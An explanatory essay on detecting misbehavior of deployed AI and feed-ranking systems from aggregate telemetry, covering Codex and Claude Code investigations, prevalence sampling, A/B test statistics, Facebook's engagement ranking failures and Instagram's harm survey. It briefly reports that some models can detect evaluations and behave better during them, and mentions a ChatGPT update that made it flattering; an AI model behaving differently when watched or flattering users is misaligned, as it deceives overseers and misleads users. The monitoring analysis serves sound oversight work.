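# Diagnosing Misbehavior of Deployed AI from Aggregate Telemetry

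## What aggregate data can show about a deployed AI

Telemetry is the data that a deployed product sends back about its use, such as counts, rates, ratings and logs. Companies that run recommender systems, the software that orders a feed on Facebook or Instagram, have long used it to find out what their systems do wrong, and companies that run language models now do the same. They need it even when they test a system before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US standards agency NIST, notes that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, and that a model can respond differently to the same input. It also describes the methods for monitoring systems after release, and even the vocabulary, as immature.

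Most telemetry reaches an operator as aggregate metrics, which are numbers computed over many users or responses, such as the share of users who return each day. These can be hard to interpret. On September 15, 2025, OpenAI launched a new model for Codex, its coding agent (a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as editing files or running commands). Public complaints about Codex increased around the launch, but OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that neither the company's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics showed any immediate sign of trouble. The new model, or some software around it, might have been worse. The users might have changed and begun giving Codex harder work. Or Codex might have been as good as before, and complaints rose because of something external, such as a rival's release or a popular thread that taught people to blame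 Codex for ordinary mistakes.

OpenAI assigned a team of engineers to investigate the complaints full-time for a week. They looked for links between hourly user retention and the model, the software version, the time of day and the hardware that served each request, and they ran test tasks on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, so the team removed them. They found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also found that users were connecting more outside tools, and that more sessions ran so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowers accuracy. OpenAI concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints. Its write-up doesn't describe any test of the third possibility, a cause in the outside world.

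This problem is called confounding. It occurs when something else that changed at the same time, or that differs between groups, produces an apparent effect or hides a real one.

### Two meanings of "without looking inside"

Telemetry is used to diagnose an AI without looking inside the system. This can mean that nobody examines the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the values it computes while running), or that staff do not read individual conversations.

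Facebook's ranking failures, Instagram's survey of bad experiences and the long-running control groups at Twitter and Meta fit both senses, because analysts could work from counts and questionnaire answers. So do the A/B tests of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flattering, and the counts that exposed training errors at ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor. OpenAI's estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users are a borderline case, since software reads the conversations. The Codex investigation fits only the first sense, because engineers did not examine the weights but did open conversations that users had submitted and trace them to the exact machine involved. Investigators of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also relied on specific examples from users, and investigators of the 2026 agent break-ins reconstructed what particular agents had done.

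Misbehavior here means any pattern in a system's behavior that its operator did not intend. This is close to the test Rao and colleagues give for what they call functionality monitoring, whether a system continues "to work as intended". The definition deliberately includes software faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three product changes, one of which contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Although nobody would say that Claude had acquired a bad goal, the case still counts as evidence, because Anthropic had to find the fault through the same complaints, metrics and tests it would need to detect one. If anything, software faults are easier to catch than bad goals, because some models can detect that they are being evaluated, as Rao and colleagues note, and could behave better during the evaluation.

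### The instruments

Prevalence is the share of views, responses or users in which a given problem occurs. Facebook (2019) compares it to the concentration of a pollutant in air. The company draws a sample of what people saw and labels how much of it broke the rules, so a post with a million views is a million times likelier to enter the sample than a post with one. In symbols,

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

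where Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. If 3 of every 1,000 views went to such items, prevalence is 0.3%.

Measuring rare problems this way takes many labels, because nearly all of them go to harmless items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this. An existing safety model scores each item for risk, and the sampler draws risky items more often. The estimate then corrects for the oversampling by dividing each drawn item's contribution by its probability of selection. For the same labeling budget, this put 6 to 11 times as many violating items in the sample. A language model labels the items and people check a random portion, so Pinterest can measure prevalence daily rather than monthly or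 quarterly, as it did with human review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) likewise mention AI tools for measuring prevalence. Labeling errors remain, and they matter more as the harm gets rarer. They are the main problem with the estimates of distress among ChatGPT users.

A user report is a complaint that someone chooses to send or post, such as a Codex user's note that the agent answered partly in Korean. The number of reports is a poor estimate of how common a problem is. At Pinterest, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. Dobi and colleagues give reasons to expect this, namely that people under-report many harms, seldom report material they went looking for, and file too few reports about rare categories to track them. A single report can still be an excellent lead because it includes details.

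In a perception survey, a platform asks a random sample of users about harm instead of waiting for users to report it. It might ask several thousand people whether they received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week, and let them judge what counts as one. This can detect harm that no written rule covers.

An A/B test randomly gives some users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. Outside events, such as a rival's release or an angry thread, reach both groups alike, so they don't confound the comparison. The analyst still has to choose a suitable metric. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave one group very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people who could not find what they wanted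 searched again and clicked more on the advertisements, which had become relatively more useful. These effects were real, but an analyst who took more queries to mean happier users would have shipped the bug. Kohavi and colleagues recommended that Bing aim instead to raise sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. Message counts for a chatbot can mislead in the same way, since a model that needs three attempts also collects more messages. User approval is not conclusive either. In the A/B tests of the April 2025 ChatGPT update, users seemed to like the new version, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

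A holdout extends the comparison made in an A/B test over a longer period. A company might keep 1% of its users off every ranking change for a year, then compare them with everyone else to measure the changes' combined effect. Holdouts and A/B tests both misestimate effects when the treatment given to one group also affects the other. Statisticians call this interference, and social networks have had to design their experiments around it.

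The last instrument, the behavioral log, matters most for agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a typical design, which records each model call and tool use as a timed step, along with the total duration and the total number of tokens, the units of text a model processes. A coding agent's log might record the agent failing to edit a file, then deleting and re-creating the whole file, a habit OpenAI learned about from Codex users' reports.

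### Detecting a problem and finding its cause

Two intervals measure how well these instruments work. Detection delay runs from the start of a fault until the operator recognizes that something is wrong. Diagnosis delay runs from then until the operator finds the cause. A signal can shorten one delay while barely affecting the other. For example, Codex users complained that tasks took too long, although OpenAI's figures for response time had improved. The explanation turned up in a few individual sessions, where the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

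The October investigation missed one Codex fault. A security measure removed settings that other programs use to find fast math and GPU libraries. On some users' machines, programs that Codex launched then fell back on slow methods without any error message. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by johnzfitch, the user who found the cause, dates the first affected release to October 1, 2025 and the report that identified the cause to January 8, 2026, 99 days later. The fix followed the next day. OpenAI's release notes confirm slowdowns of more than tenfold and credit the user's investigation.

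OpenAI announced its investigation in late October, so one could divide the 99 days into about three weeks for detection and eleven for diagnosis. That split is generous to OpenAI, which knew by then only that people were unhappy. Complaints had begun in mid-September, before this fault existed, so it cannot have caused the first ones, though it may well have contributed to later ones. The fault stayed hidden because it acted before most of the program's logging had started, and because it affected only people with particular setups, so an average over all users would barely have moved.

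In the spring of 2026, Anthropic struggled at first to distinguish reports of problems with Claude Code from the normal variation in user feedback. Once it began investigating, it still took more than a week to find one of the three causes. Diagnosis can come late even when the symptom is obvious. OpenAI counted how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins, but it was already training its next model by the time it found the reason.

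### How many users it takes

Whether a metric can reveal a fault at all depends largely on sample size. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user gives a thumbs-down, the number of users needed in each group of an A/B test is roughly

n ≈ 16p(1−p)/d²

Here n is the number of users per group, p is the baseline rate, and d is the difference to detect, with p and d written as fractions. The product p(1−p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, a measure of how much it varies by chance from user to user. The factor of 16 assumes 80% power, meaning the test will detect a real difference of size d four times in five, and 5% significance, meaning it will wrongly report a difference about one time in twenty when none exists. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives the factor as 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7, which practitioners round up to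 16.

Suppose 10% of users give a thumbs-down (p = 0.10) and the operator wants to notice a rise to 11% (d = 0.01). The operator then needs n ≈ 16 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.01² = 14,400 users per group. Noticing a rise half as large takes four times as many users, 57,600, because d is squared.

The rule helps explain why Codex's main metrics could stay flat. Suppose the language-switching bug affected 0.25% of users and all of them gave a thumbs-down. Against a 10% baseline, d is at most 0.0025, so n is about 230,000 per group. Suppose instead that the operator counts language switches directly, and that they almost never happen without the bug. For events this rare, p should be the average of the two groups' rates, here 0.00125, and n falls to about 3,200. A narrow count can therefore detect a bug with about one-seventieth of the sample a broad one needs, but the operator has to know what to count.

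The rule also assumes independent observations. Sessions from one person resemble each other, so a thousand sessions from a hundred people carry less information than a thousand from a thousand people. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the standard formula gives a required sample size of 1,440 sessions per group, while a version that accounts for this resemblance gives nearly 4,000. They report that one real experiment planned for a week needed four.

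### A feed and an agent as things to measure

A recommender chooses among items that already exist. For each candidate post, it predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, such as liking, commenting or hiding. It multiplies each probability by a value the company has assigned to that action, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by the total. If a like is worth 1 and a comment 5, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A recommender is convenient to measure because it logs the actions it predicts, the company can change one value and A/B test the result, and the same post goes to many people, so one label can cover a million views.

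Agents are hard to assess from aggregate data. Their outputs are open-ended, and two users seldom receive the same one, so a label on one session applies only to that session. Their tasks are long, and a user may not complain about a mistake at the seventh step until the fiftieth, if at all. The failure rate also depends on whether you count steps or tasks, because a fault in 1% of steps can spoil a large share of tasks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 74% of the deployed agents it studied depended mainly on human evaluation, and that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. People can check runs that short, but longer runs require more reliance on logs and automated labels, which reveal more of users' private work as they become more detailed.

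Baselines may not carry over from one model to the next either. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learned to recognize failing runs from one small open model's logs and was then tested on a different model doing the same tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.53, and it raised false alarms on three-quarters of the healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model's logs, it scored 0.89. The test involved small models, and larger ones may differ less from each other. But if the result holds for them, an operator who has just launched a new model, as OpenAI had in September 2025, has to establish a new baseline just as complaints start to arrive.

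## Facebook's News Feed: two ranking failures

A feed is easier to measure than an agent, and Facebook measured its News Feed closely. But the company took most of a year to recognize that a January 2018 ranking change was rewarding hostile posts, and about five months to fix a fault that let misinformation surge in October 2021. Most of what outsiders know about the first case comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to the US authorities in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, includes many of them.

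### The points formula

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before. Staff never fully worked out why, but they suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends. The company decided to rank posts by how much "meaningful social interaction", or MSI, they would produce. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, citing internal notes, reports that a team built the first version in little more than a month. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, though the note describing this work doesn't mention asking them about the content of posts. Facebook tested the new ranking three times, at various strengths, on a subset of users and announced the change on January 11, 2018.

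A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text, was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment of five different words could qualify. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructs how the ranking used these points in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. In simplified form,

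score = a × Σₖ wₖpₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, wₖ is its weight in points, and a is a multiplier for how close the viewer is to the person posting. Metz gives multipliers of 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose a viewer could see either a friend's holiday photo or a friend's post attacking a politician, and set a to 1 for both. The photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of an emoji reaction and a 0.5% chance of a significant comment. The political post has a 3% chance of a like, a 4% chance of an angry reaction and a 3% chance of a significant comment.

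photo: 1 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.005 = 0.40

attack: 1 × 0.03 + 5 × 0.04 + 30 × 0.03 = 1.13

The viewer is nearly seven times as likely to like the photo as the attack, but the attack scores almost three times as high and appears first. If the attack comes from a fellow group member instead, its score falls to 0.57, which is still higher than the photo's. Only a stranger's attack, at 0.34, scores lower than the photo. Four-fifths of the attack's points come from comments, and the formula gives an angry comment as many points as a kind one.

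### Warnings from 2018 and 2019

The first problem Facebook caught concerned its own growth. In April 2018, according to Metz, staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. Facebook's metrics could therefore detect a loss in one country, on one kind of phone, about three months after launch, though the loss was in daily use, which the company already counted. By the end of September, staff had chosen a mix of MSI and video for 11 countries.

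That summer, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal found this in internal documents and reported it in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Perception surveys, which Instagram later used to measure bad experiences, gave the earliest sign of a problem with the content. But the sign was ambiguous. Facebook had deliberately cut back professional content, so a user who missed the videos might have given the same answer as one who was tired of quarrels.

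Tests in August 2018 gave more favorable results. Time on the platform had fallen, as Mark Zuckerberg had said it would, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Managers had some reason to trust these figures over the surveys, since they came from tests and recorded what people did. But quarrels also produce comments and bring people back to read the replies, which is why the ranking favored them and why these figures improved.

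In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official. He wrote that the most divisive material was going viral and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. The company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people.

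Facebook had reason to be cautious about Peretti's complaint, because he had a commercial motive to find fault with the new ranking. It hurt publishers by design, and BuzzFeed's traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower than in the previous six months. But he had also described a pattern that Facebook could check, and in November 2018 an internal researcher found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. An analysis of 13 other popular publishers and sites showed that the problem went well beyond BuzzFeed. This was only a correlation, since an inflammatory subject can attract both clicks and angry comments, but it gave Facebook evidence from its own data that publishers could profit from hostility.

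The clearest account of people changing their behavior came from politics. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and it attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

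### How far outside evidence supports the parties

The 80% figure is one unnamed team's estimate of its own conduct, and a party that had become more negative might prefer to blame an algorithm. The Washington Post, in a report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), asked the Polish analytics firm Sotrender to examine the parties' public posts. Sotrender found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power and well before the ranking changed. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Sotrender looked only at official pages, and much of the political conflict took place elsewhere, so the parties' account could still be right about their wider campaigns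 even if it is wrong about these pages.

The Polish team was probably not typical either. *Patterns of negative campaigning*, a study of the 2019 European election, used human coders to classify 8,132 Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries. Negative posts were less common than positive or neutral ones, but they drew more shares. So the incentive the parties complained of was visible across Europe, though most parties had not responded to it as strongly as the Polish team said it had. Data from a single election can't show whether negative posts had a smaller advantage before 2018.

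Two American studies compare periods before and after the change. Kevin Reuning and his co-authors followed the pages of local parties on Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. Engagement with Republican pages rose markedly on Facebook by the fall of 2018 but not on Twitter, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The comparison with Twitter helps control for confounding, because a national event such as the midterm campaign should affect both platforms. Reuning said the researchers could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

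*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) analyzed posts from a random tenth of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. It used data from before January 2018 to project how the political share of those posts would have developed without the change. The actual share was 15.5% above the projection over the first year and 22.1% above it over four years. These are relative increases, so a projected share of 20% would become about 23% in the first year. The number of political posts barely changed, so the share rose because there were fewer other posts.

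Zaman and colleagues infer that Facebook's ranking filtered out non-political posts, but their data cover what pages and groups published, not what the feed displayed. A better explanation may be that publishers cut back on posts that no longer reached readers, which would match Peretti's complaint. The study can't settle this, because a four-year projection also reflects anything else that changed in that time, and political posts aren't necessarily hostile.

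### Why a test on users could not show what writers would do

Facebook's tests could divide users but not publishers into groups, because a publisher such as BuzzFeed writes one post that people in both groups may see.

Suppose that under the old ranking, a publisher's post gets 100,000 views whether it is calm or angry. Under the new ranking, a calm post gets 60,000 and an angry one 150,000. If Facebook tests the new ranking on 1% of users, the calm post gets 99,600 views in total and the angry post 100,500. The publisher would never notice a difference of less than 1% among the normal variation in its traffic, so it goes on writing as before. The test therefore shows how the new ranking sorts the kinds of posts publishers already write. After a full launch, the angry post gets two and a half times as many views as the calm one, which gives the publisher a strong reason to write angrier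 posts.

Keeping a control group after launch doesn't solve the problem. If 1% of users stay on the old ranking, their feeds still draw on what publishers now write. They see angrier posts too, so comparing the groups misses the harm they share. This is a case of interference, which designers of control groups at Twitter and Meta also had to deal with. Cameron and colleagues list a document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", which suggests that Facebook kept such a group that year. Facebook could have used it to learn whether people preferred one ordering of posts to another, but not what a Polish party would have posted if the ranking had never changed.

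Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, cite the BuzzFeed and Polish cases and add a second difficulty, that producers often take time to adapt. A two-week test will miss a change in editorial habits that takes six months. Narayanan extends the argument to harms to society as a whole. If a ranking damages a country's politics, people in the control group live with the damage too. They have as much reason to leave the platform as people in the test group, so even a test lasting years may not show a difference.

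Hron and colleagues propose an audit before launch instead. They model producers as players in a game, each choosing what to make in order to win as much exposure as possible. The probability that user c sees producer i's item is

pᵢ(c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) / Σⱼ exp(⟨c, sⱼ⟩/τ)

Here c and sᵢ are lists of numbers that describe the user's tastes and the item, and ⟨c, sᵢ⟩ measures how well they match. The temperature τ controls how evenly the system spreads exposure. If two items match a user at 1.0 and 0.5, and τ is 0.5, the system shows the better match about 73% of the time. The auditor then searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no producer can gain by changing only their own, and examines the kind of content in it.

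The method assumes that producers are rational and well informed, and Hron and colleagues demonstrated it only on film and music data. To apply it to Facebook, an analyst would have had to treat hostility as something producers can vary. It might have been enough for Facebook to do a cruder audit, listing the posts that gained most under the new weights and asking whether publishers could easily make more of them.

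### Knowing and acting

Facebook took ten months to detect the problem if the November 2018 memo counts as detection, or five to seven months if the summer surveys do. But staff could not yet have told from the surveys what had gone wrong. By April 2019 they also had a broad diagnosis. A data scientist wrote that publishers and political operatives were relying on negativity and sensationalism because the ranking favored reshares. He proposed slowing "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

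Facebook's data scientists later narrowed the cause to a component called downstream MSI, which raised a post's rank if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rise in one person's feed because of how strangers several reshares away were predicted to react. Internal researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In early tests on civic and health posts, reducing the downstream component reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

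The restriction came about a year after the April 2019 memo and covered only part of the feed. It also relied on software to identify civic and health posts. While planning the *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a month-long test in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence, staff noted that the civic classifier had low coverage in many of them, so one arm of the test would remove the downstream component from all posts.

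In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, briefed Zuckerberg on applying the change more broadly. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but that the company would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. Facebook was judging the repair by the metric that had caused the damage, and any effective repair would probably have lowered it, because the hostile comments that a repair would discourage were worth 30 points each. In August 2021, 28 months after the data scientist's memo, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Most of the delay after April 2019 was in acting on the problem, so more telemetry would not necessarily have shortened it.

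*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses the documents to trace a similar history for the angry reaction. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts. That summer, staff proposed reducing the weight of several reactions, but the company dropped a worldwide change at the last minute. It set the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall.

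That result weakens the case for having waited, at least for this weight. But the angry reaction was not necessarily the main fault. Without the points from angry reactions, the attack in the earlier example still scores 0.93, more than twice as much as the photo, because of its comments. Narayanan points out that Facebook cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of comments high. He suspects that this favored divisive posts again, though the available documents are too few to confirm it.

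Facebook publicly denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a Facebook memo to staff from the autumn of 2021, adds that polarization had fallen in several countries where many people use social media, and that divisive content also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank content. The memo also defends the research behind MSI and says hate speech accounts for about 0.05% of views.

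These are good arguments against treating Facebook as the chief cause of polarization. But the company's own researchers had made a narrower claim, that its ranking rewarded publishers and parties for negativity. A long-term trend in American politics doesn't bear on that claim. The hate speech figure doesn't either, because it only counts posts that break a rule, and a party that devotes 80% of its posts to attacking its opponents may not break any.

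### The demotion failure of 2021–22

The second case concerns demotion, in which Facebook leaves a post up but lowers its rank so that fewer people see it. The company demotes posts that its outside fact-checkers have rated false and posts that its software has flagged as possible rule violations but nobody has reviewed yet.

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Views of accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods were rising by as much as 30% worldwide, when they should have been falling. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which drew on a leaked internal report, the engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. They found that the system had also failed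 to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

The fault entered the system in 2019, according to the internal documents, but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Facebook detected it 21 to 33 months after its introduction, though probably soon after the first visible surge; The Verge gives no exact dates. The delay after the surge reflects how well Facebook monitored views of known offenders, while the longer delay shows that an output metric can't reveal a fault before it affects the output. Diagnosis took up to about five months more. Intermittent faults are hard to trace because engineers who change something just before a surge fades may wrongly credit that change with fixing it.

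Demotions had failed before, even though the code that applied them worked. Merrill and Oremus describe a flaw that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but the system set no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. A demotion that halved the score left such a post with 500 million points, still at the top of the feed. There is no evidence that this flaw caused the 2021 surge. But to catch a flaw like this, operators have to count the views that demoted posts receive, because a log confirming that the system applied each demotion would have looked normal.

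Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the bug but disputed its importance. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said it had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. According to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), he also said that the report "vastly overstated" the bug. He said it affected only a very small number of views, because most posts are never eligible for demotion, and that fact-checking labels and the removal of prohibited posts continued to work.

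Osborne's statement is compatible with a 30% rise. If repeat offenders normally received 0.1% of all views, a 30% rise would take them to 0.13%, an extra 3 views in every 10,000. That would be obvious in a count of repeat offenders' views but would barely change a metric for the whole feed. According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views had also been exposed to potential "integrity risks", which is presumably the share the faulty system handled, not the share that was harmful. Meta published no figures that would settle the matter. Carpenter (2022) noted in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that nobody outside the company knew how many posts had benefited or how many extra views they had received.

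The surge was easy to recognize because the previous weeks' figures provided a baseline and everyone agreed that known offenders should not be gaining views. The MSI change had no such baseline for what people wrote. Publishers and political parties adapted at their own pace, over a period that included elections, which can on their own make posts more hostile. The ranking team could see the responsible weights the whole time, whereas the engineers in 2021 could see the damage but had to search for the bug.

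Fixing the bug restored the demotions without sacrificing anything Facebook wanted to keep, but changing the MSI weights risked lowering a metric the company was trying to raise. Changing the weights also could not by itself undo what publishers and parties had learned. In October 2021, a year after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, the far-right Polish party Confederation told the Washington Post that it had not noticed much impact.

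## Instagram's survey of bad experiences

The hate speech figure that Facebook quoted in its defense counted only posts that break a rule. In 2021, researchers at Instagram, which Meta also owns, tried to measure other harms by asking users what had happened to them. About half of the respondents reported at least one bad experience in the past week, although the survey asked each person about only five kinds.

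Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from Arturo Béjar, an engineer who led Facebook's safety teams from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. He told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) that he wanted to understand why his daughter and her friends had faced repeated unwanted sexual advances since they were 14.

### Three ways of counting harm

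Meta's published measure of bullying and harassment on Instagram was prevalence, which it put at 0.08% in 2021, or 8 in every 10,000 views. Béjar's *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* argues that this figure misrepresents the problem, because 28% of people surveyed in the same period said they had witnessed bullying in the past seven days.

The two numbers conflict less than they seem to, since one counts views and the other counts people. If each view has a 0.08% chance of showing bullying, the chance that someone sees it at least once in n views is

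1 − (1 − 0.0008)ⁿ

This reaches 28% at about 410 views a week, or 59 a day, which is not many for a regular user. The formula assumes that bullying is spread evenly, but some people see far more of it than others, so reaching 28% of users would take more views. Still, many users can experience bullying when its prevalence is tiny, even if users and moderators agree completely about what bullying is.

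Other evidence suggests that they often disagree. Béjar testified that well over 90% of the issues people reported to Facebook before 2015 did not violate its policies. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. His notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a collection he made public in 2023, cite 2018 Facebook data in which users rated borderline content just as harmful as content that broke the rules. He also describes how someone commented "Get back to the kitchen" when his daughter posted about cars. The comment upset her but was far from breaking a rule, so comments like it would not raise prevalence, however many girls received them.

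User reports can capture such comments, but only if the person decides to complain and finds a category that fits. A perception survey requires neither. Meta already ran one on Facebook and Instagram, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS). It estimated the share of users who believed they had seen a given problem in the last seven days, and users also said how intense the experience was. TRIPS missed harms that people don't notice. For instance, someone who believes a false story probably won't say they have seen anything misleading. It also mainly covered problems that Meta's policies already addressed.

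### How the 2021 survey worked

Instagram's researchers designed a broader survey called BEEF, after their Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Instagram (2024) describes it in internal slides that became an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The researchers collected complaints from every channel they had, including interviews, user reports and app-store reviews, and chose the top 22 issues. These included hate and bullying, unwanted sexual advances, feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts, app crashes and too many ads.

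In late June and early July 2021, Instagram asked each respondent about five of the 22 issues, chosen at random. For each issue, respondents could answer that it had happened in the past week, longer ago or never. If someone had experienced any of the five, the software picked one of those at random for follow-up questions about where on Instagram it had happened, how often, who was responsible and what the respondent had done about it.

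To find out whether Instagram's efforts were working, the researchers also surveyed two groups. The production group used Instagram as normal. The holdout group had not received the changes that the well-being team and related teams made in the first half of 2021. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between the groups. For an issue that affects 10% of users, that takes about 14,400 answers per group, as in the earlier thumbs-down example.

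Since each person answered only five of the 22 questions, collecting 14,400 answers on each issue would take about 63,000 people in the production group alone. That fits Béjar's statement that the survey reached hundreds of thousands of people. The holdout group needed fewer people because the researchers asked it only about issues that some team was working on.

A one-point target is harder to meet for a rare problem than for a common one. If 10% of users receive unwanted advances, the company has to remove a tenth of the problem to achieve a one-point fall. If 2% of users see drug sales, it has to remove half.

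### What it found

Fewer people in the production group than in the holdout had recently seen violent images that bothered them, and fewer had trouble posting a picture or video. But more people in the production group worried about how Instagram might use their data. Instagram reports no other significant differences. These three remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of comparisons. Ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, for example, produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

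The privacy result shows what surveys can add. Counting rule-breaking posts could not have revealed a worry about data, because the worry is not a piece of content. But the comparison can't identify which change caused the worry, because the holdout group had missed several changes. It may also understate some benefits. If a new feature discouraged a harasser from messaging strangers, people in the holdout would also hear from him less often.

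In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. The share who had experienced at least one of all 22 must be higher. If the issues were equally common and independent, each would have a rate of about 13.5%, and about 96% of users would have experienced at least one. The true figure is probably well below that, because bad experiences tend to cluster in the same people. Someone who merely saw too many ads also counts as much towards the 51.6% as someone who received a threat, so the figure does not mean that half of users suffered serious harm.

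The follow-up questions were more useful for diagnosis. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said it had happened in direct messages or chat, and 93.8% said they didn't know the sender. Instagram learned this without reading anyone's messages. The answers also showed that the choice of metric affects priorities. Political posts ranked 12th by the share of people who felt they had seen too many, but 7th when the researchers accounted for how often each person felt this way.

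### What a dashboard of reports would show

In October 2021, Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to warn them about the gap between Meta's figures and what users experienced. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience each week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports led Instagram to take the content down. For a million users, that gives:

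- 510,000 with a bad experience
- 5,100 who report one
- 102 whose report leads to a removal

A dashboard that counted reports would show a problem affecting about 0.5% of users, or 0.01% if it counted only reports that led to a removal. A manager might also see that 98% of reports led to no removal and conclude that people mostly complain about minor things, when many of them may have been describing real harm that the rules did not cover.

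The funnel overstates how badly the reporting system fails. The 51% includes people whose only complaint was a crash or too many ads, where there is no offending post to take down. Béjar's email also gives no source for the 1% and the 2%. A fairer funnel would follow a single issue, such as unwanted advances, from experience to report to response.

Whatever the exact figures, the main weakness of reports is that people who report are not a random sample of people who were harmed, and the reporting rate differs from one problem to another. Suppose 100,000 people receive unwanted advances and 0.5% of them report it, while 50,000 people hear from fake accounts and 4% report that. The dashboard shows 500 reports of advances and 2,000 of fake accounts, so the less common problem looks four times as large. If Instagram then adds an easy way to report advances and the rate rises to 3%, the dashboard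 shows a sixfold increase even though advances are no more common than before.

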